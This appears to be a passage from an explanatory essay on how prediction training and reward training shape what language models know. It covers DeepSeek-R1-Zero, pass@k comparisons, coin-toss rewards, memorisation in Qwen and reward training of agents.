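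Researchers still disagree about whether larger networks with broader objectives will eventually learn the same details too. Huh and colleagues expect networks to become more alike as they grow. Koepke and colleagues found that neither stronger language models nor longer captions closed the gap between text and pictures, but different inputs could explain that gap even if the objectives were the same. None of the experiments covered here varied the objective while also scaling a network up to the size of a modern language model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no agreement on what the networks would converge on.

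Reading a network's features is more useful than comparing neighbours for finding out what the network could do with a new goal. Hermann and Lampinen's test is a lenient way to change the goal. The frozen network gets a new task, naming the colour instead of the shape, and only a simple predictor learns from new labelled examples. The network trained on shape passes in part, because it keeps some colour information. A similarity score could miss this, and it could also make a difference look more important than it is. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that many pairs of networks performed well on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, despite having quite different representations.

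### States and the effects of actions

A planner needs to know what will happen after each action, and knowing which inputs are similar doesn't tell it that. Two networks may both represent a picture of the raised bridge as similar to a picture of a boat, even if neither can predict how long a courier who waits at the bridge will be delayed.

The similarity that Huh and colleagues derive from their idealised world depends on how often *a* and *b* occur close together, regardless of which comes first. So it could link the boat to the raised bridge, but it couldn't show whether the bridge goes up before or after the boat passes. It also leaves out the courier's choices, which a world model needs.

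*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that researchers have studied the Platonic representation hypothesis in static domains such as vision and language, but have largely not explored whether it extends to transitions that depend on actions. Two agents could represent every state identically and still predict different outcomes for the same action, such as taking the ring road.

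## Language models trained first to predict and then on reward

Companies train their largest networks, which are language models, first to predict text and then on reward for what they write. When reward training begins, a model already has most of the knowledge it will ever have. Reward training is therefore the largest practical attempt to fit a goal to knowledge that a network acquired for another purpose.

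### From predictor to policy

In the first stage, the network reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. The error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 2.3 when the probability is 0.1 and 0.7 when the probability is 0.5. The trained network is called a base model.

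The prediction error doesn't refer to any goal, but a base model can still act. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This makes the model a policy, since it chooses the next action (a token) from what it has observed (the text so far). It chooses by writing whatever would probably have come next in the texts it learned from, contrary to Silver and colleagues' 2021 argument that prediction gives an agent no way to choose an action.

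In the second stage, the model answers questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with one correct number or code that has to pass tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It makes rewarded answers more likely by adjusting the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge. In AIXI, one could replace the goal without changing the predictor. A language model has no separate place for the goal, so learning to pursue a goal also changes the predictor.

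### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without giving it worked solutions to copy. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. The prompt told the model to reason before answering but not how to reason.

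The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared them with one another:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*. Training makes an answer more likely if *Aᵢ* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, *Aᵢ* is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If none is correct, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

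If the model solved a question once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts would include a correct answer only 1.6% of the time, and DeepSeek's training went through its questions only about 1.6 times. So the model must have learned mostly from questions it could already sometimes solve, though what it learned from them may have helped it solve harder ones.

Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 updates of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its first-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 problems for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the first preprint gave 71.0%.) Combining several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

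The model developed some habits that were not directly rewarded. Its answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. It checked its work more often, tried other approaches, and at one point in training suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more. Silver and colleagues predicted this kind of result. But the answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the reward did not discourage either problem.

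However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3 Base on 500 maths problems and found that it wrote "wait", "aha" and similar remarks before any reward training. The base model had learned to predict text in which people reconsider their steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote such remarks more often, but answers that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for its work in maths, coding and logic, but it also did well in other subjects. It answered 75.8% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1, the company's more polished successor. It presumably learned the facts of biology and chemistry by predicting text. It was much worse at following detailed instructions, scoring 46.6% against 83.3% for DeepSeek-R1, which had also learned from written examples and from rewards based on people's preferences.

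Guo and colleagues conclude that base models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock it. This leaves open whether the reward gave the model new abilities or brought out ones it already had.

### One attempt or 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* *Beyond the Base Model?* They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right, a measure called pass@*k*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

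$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has an easy problem and a hard one. The base model solves the easy problem on 30% of its attempts and the hard one on 2%. After reward training, it solves the easy one on 90% and the hard one on 0.1%. The average scores for the two problems are:

| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
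| 128 | 96% | 56% |

Reward training almost triples the score on the first attempt, but by eight attempts the base model scores higher. This could happen if the easier and harder problems need different methods. Training would favour the method that usually earns the reward, and the model would gradually stop trying the method that only the harder problem needs.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, in code and in maths problems with pictures. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 with versions that had received reward training. The trained versions did better with one attempt or a few, and the starting models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. (For code and pictures, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions,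 so they weren't strictly base models.)

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on the training questions and on new ones:

| Updates | Training questions, 1 attempt | Training questions, 256 attempts | New questions, 1 attempt | New questions, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
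| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss at 256 attempts is much smaller than the gain at one, and less consistent than Yue and colleagues suggest. They tried six training algorithms, and all six resulting models scored within about two points of the starting model at 256 attempts on these questions. On an easier test, all six scored slightly higher than the starting model. The evidence that reward training didn't widen the range of problems the model could solve is therefore stronger than the evidence that it narrowed that range.

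The models solved almost no new problems after training on reward. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

A model given many attempts might reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25.

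The base model's 256 attempts are of little use without a way to tell which is right. Reward training builds some of that checking into the model in advance, which is valuable even if it adds no new ability.

Pass@*k* also can't give an absolute distinction between new abilities and old ones. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random typing would solve any problem. AlphaZero's untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so it could in principle have played a perfect game of chess by chance, but that doesn't mean it already knew how to play. The distinction depends on how rare the successes are. Yue and colleagues argue that the base models' successes were common enough to count as existing abilities, since they appeared within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

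### Rewards from a coin toss

If reward training mainly brings out existing abilities, the reward might not need to be very good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how bad it could be in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had already learned from a lot of mathematical text, with the algorithm that DeepSeek used, and changed only what earned the reward. The gains are in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

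| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, although they carry no information about which answers are right. Because they treat all answers alike, one would expect their effects to cancel out on average.

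The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Other Qwen models improved with most of these rewards, but Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward was informative. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than any of the models, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

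Shao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training on reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code for 65% of the problems, though it could not run it. It got 60.9% of those problems right, against 28.0% of the rest. Training on any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of problems it answered with code to about 90% or more. Asking for code in the prompt also raised its score.

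In the revised version of their paper, they add an explanation of how rewards assigned by coin toss could strengthen a habit. The algorithm limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and they argue that this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. A habit that works well on maths problems then becomes more common whether or not the reward is informative. They conclude that the resulting gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

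*Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although that model almost never wrote code, so the habit of writing code can't be the only one that matters.

### Memory and starting scores

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen had seen the test problems while learning to predict text. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the whole question. Llama 3.1 completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

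To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on new, randomly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers gave steady gains, assigning rewards by coin toss made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that rewards unrelated to correctness help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised.

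*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination affected its experiments, because Qwen's developers list none of its training sets among their sources. This is weak evidence, since such a list wouldn't reveal whether problems from those sets had been copied onto ordinary web pages.

Another part of the gain may come from how Shao and colleagues measured the starting point. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on reward training with standard evaluations of the same models, and found that most of the papers had set the starting scores too low. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of Shao and colleagues' paper, gives a starting score of 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in the standard evaluation. Training on coin-toss rewards had brought the model to 70.8%, so the gain would be 6.5 points from the higher starting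 score instead of 21.4.

Prompts alone can produce gains of this size. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt that had nothing to do with maths raised the model's score by 19.4 points. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single worked example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%. That is higher than the score after coin-toss training and only a little below the 78.5% reached by training with correct rewards, although the scores come from different evaluations. Much of the model's initial shortfall seems to have come from producing the wrong kind of text.

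### What the model has to know first

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used coin-toss rewards to test what a model already knows in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They gave newly generated school maths problems to copies of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its prediction training. Two copies both started at 3.5%, but after the same training with correct rewards, the best run from the earlier copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the later copy reached 55%. The later stages of prediction training had evidently prepared the model in ways that its starting score didn't reflect.

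Mao and colleagues distinguish three stages. Early in prediction training, even correct rewards hardly help. Later, correct rewards help, but rewards assigned by coin toss still have little effect. Once the model has begun training on a smaller, selected collection of text with more task-related material, coin-toss rewards also produce large gains in some runs. The problems were new, so memorised answers can't explain all of the gains.

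They then trained two copies of the model, one saved before training on this selected text and one saved just after it began, on the same answers with the same coin tosses. When the earlier copy wrote the answers, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, while the earlier copy never got above 9.5%. Since the answers and coin tosses were the same, the difference must come from what the copies had learned before.

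The best runs are misleading on their own, though. The later copy gained only 4.5 points on average over its 16 runs. One run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 must have gained less than half a point each on average. Picking that run by its test score uses the correct answers after all. The uneven gains also make it easier to reconcile Mao and colleagues with Wu and colleagues, who found that coin-toss training was unstable and gave no reliable gain.

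In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every maths question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, a copy of the model that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% under coin-toss rewards. When the whole prompt was random, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it gets the model to produce the kind of text in which maths solutions appear, and training can then strengthen whatever the model produces.

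*Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares three explanations of the coin-toss gains (the update limit, contamination, and the general strength of the model) but leaves the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. More than one explanation could be correct, and in all three the gains come from something the model had before it was trained on reward.

### Longer training and agents

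Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reward training would let a model overtake its base model. The main attempt to show that it can is ProRL, a method that trains for longer on a wider variety of tasks and periodically resets the reference model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says that ProRL reported lasting growth in what the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks and on tasks unlike its training data, but no further progress on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, and credits training on a planned sequence of tasks with improving reasoning.

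The engineering report *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small test with the opposite result. With 64 attempts each, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems and its reward-trained version solved 19. The reward-trained version solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve. The engineers cancelled a longer run because of this result. They note that 30 problems is a small sample and that they didn't test ProRL's method.

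Better evidence for new abilities comes from agents, which work over many steps and see the results of what they do. Yue and colleagues had suggested that reward training might need this kind of interaction. *KARL* (2026) trained an existing model, GLM 4.5 Air, as an agent for knowledge tasks. After three rounds, the best of the trained model's two attempts scored higher on average than the best of the original's 16, and the trained model solved some tasks that the original hadn't.

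Sixteen attempts are too few to settle the question, because in the maths experiments the starting models often overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. But doing better in two attempts than the starting model did in sixteen is a large improvement, and it's harder to explain by a better prompt or a habit of writing code.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving a problem that the original model would never solve, however often it tried. No finite test can confirm that a model would never succeed. If a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, a test with 1,024 attempts will miss the ability 99% of the time. But a training run with 5 million attempts at such problems would produce about 50 successes and could make them common. Under this definition, the model already had the ability before training, even though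 it was too rare to use or notice.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reward can make a model's common answers more consistent and its rare answers more frequent. Reaching answers that the model would practically never produce requires something more, such as a search procedure, a tool or new information from outside. On this view, the reward signal alone doesn't create abilities, but reinforcement learning can do so when it changes what the model is able to try. AlphaZero fits this account, because its search found moves that its network would have rated as unlikely.

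Most of this evidence comes from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, since the comparison needs a copy of the model from before reward training. It's a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, whose makers train them for much longer and on more varied tasks.

### What the reward added

A base model can continue a maths problem as a good student would, as a careless one would, or by changing the subject. Reward training made it much more likely to write like the good student. That accounts for most of the measured gains and is very useful in practice. The share of contest problems that DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved on its first attempt rose from about one in six to more than three in four.

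Whether the reward was correct mattered most on problems the model couldn't solve from memory. On Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards worked reliably, and the team reports that those rewards took the model past its original ceiling. For MATH-500, they had estimated such a ceiling from 16 attempts, which makes it much easier to pass than one estimated from the 256 attempts that Yue and colleagues used.

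For the second question, whether the objective decides what an agent knows, the more important result is that the knowledge survived the change of objective. A network that had learned to predict text could pursue correct answers after seeing a single worked example. This is close to a strict goal swap, though not a perfect one, because the training text already contained many maths problems with their solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also reports that reward training on maths preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than training on written solutions did.

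### Whether prediction was nearly enough

Prediction has been a much better way to acquire knowledge than Silver and colleagues' doubts in 2021 would suggest. After learning to predict text, Yue and colleagues' base model could solve 23 of 30 contest problems at least once, and training it on reward added no others.

Prediction training also widened the range of problems a model could solve, which reward training had not done. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model trained to predict solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and it outperformed its base model however many attempts the two were given. But DeepSeek-R1 had also gone through reward training, so some of what the smaller model learned from it may have come from reward.

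A language model trained on reward alone, without first learning to predict text, would practically never receive a reward to learn from. A network with random settings that chooses among 100,000 tokens would write a particular string of five tokens about once in 10²⁵ attempts, so it would practically never answer a question correctly. Yue and colleagues give this as one reason why language differs from Go, where a random player wins half its games against another random player.

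Silver and colleagues can answer that people pursuing goals wrote the text, so a language model learns from it what reward taught them, as people do from books. Their hypothesis also does not require an agent to learn from reward alone. But the base models learned to predict without being trained to get reward, and they acquired most of their knowledge before reward training began.
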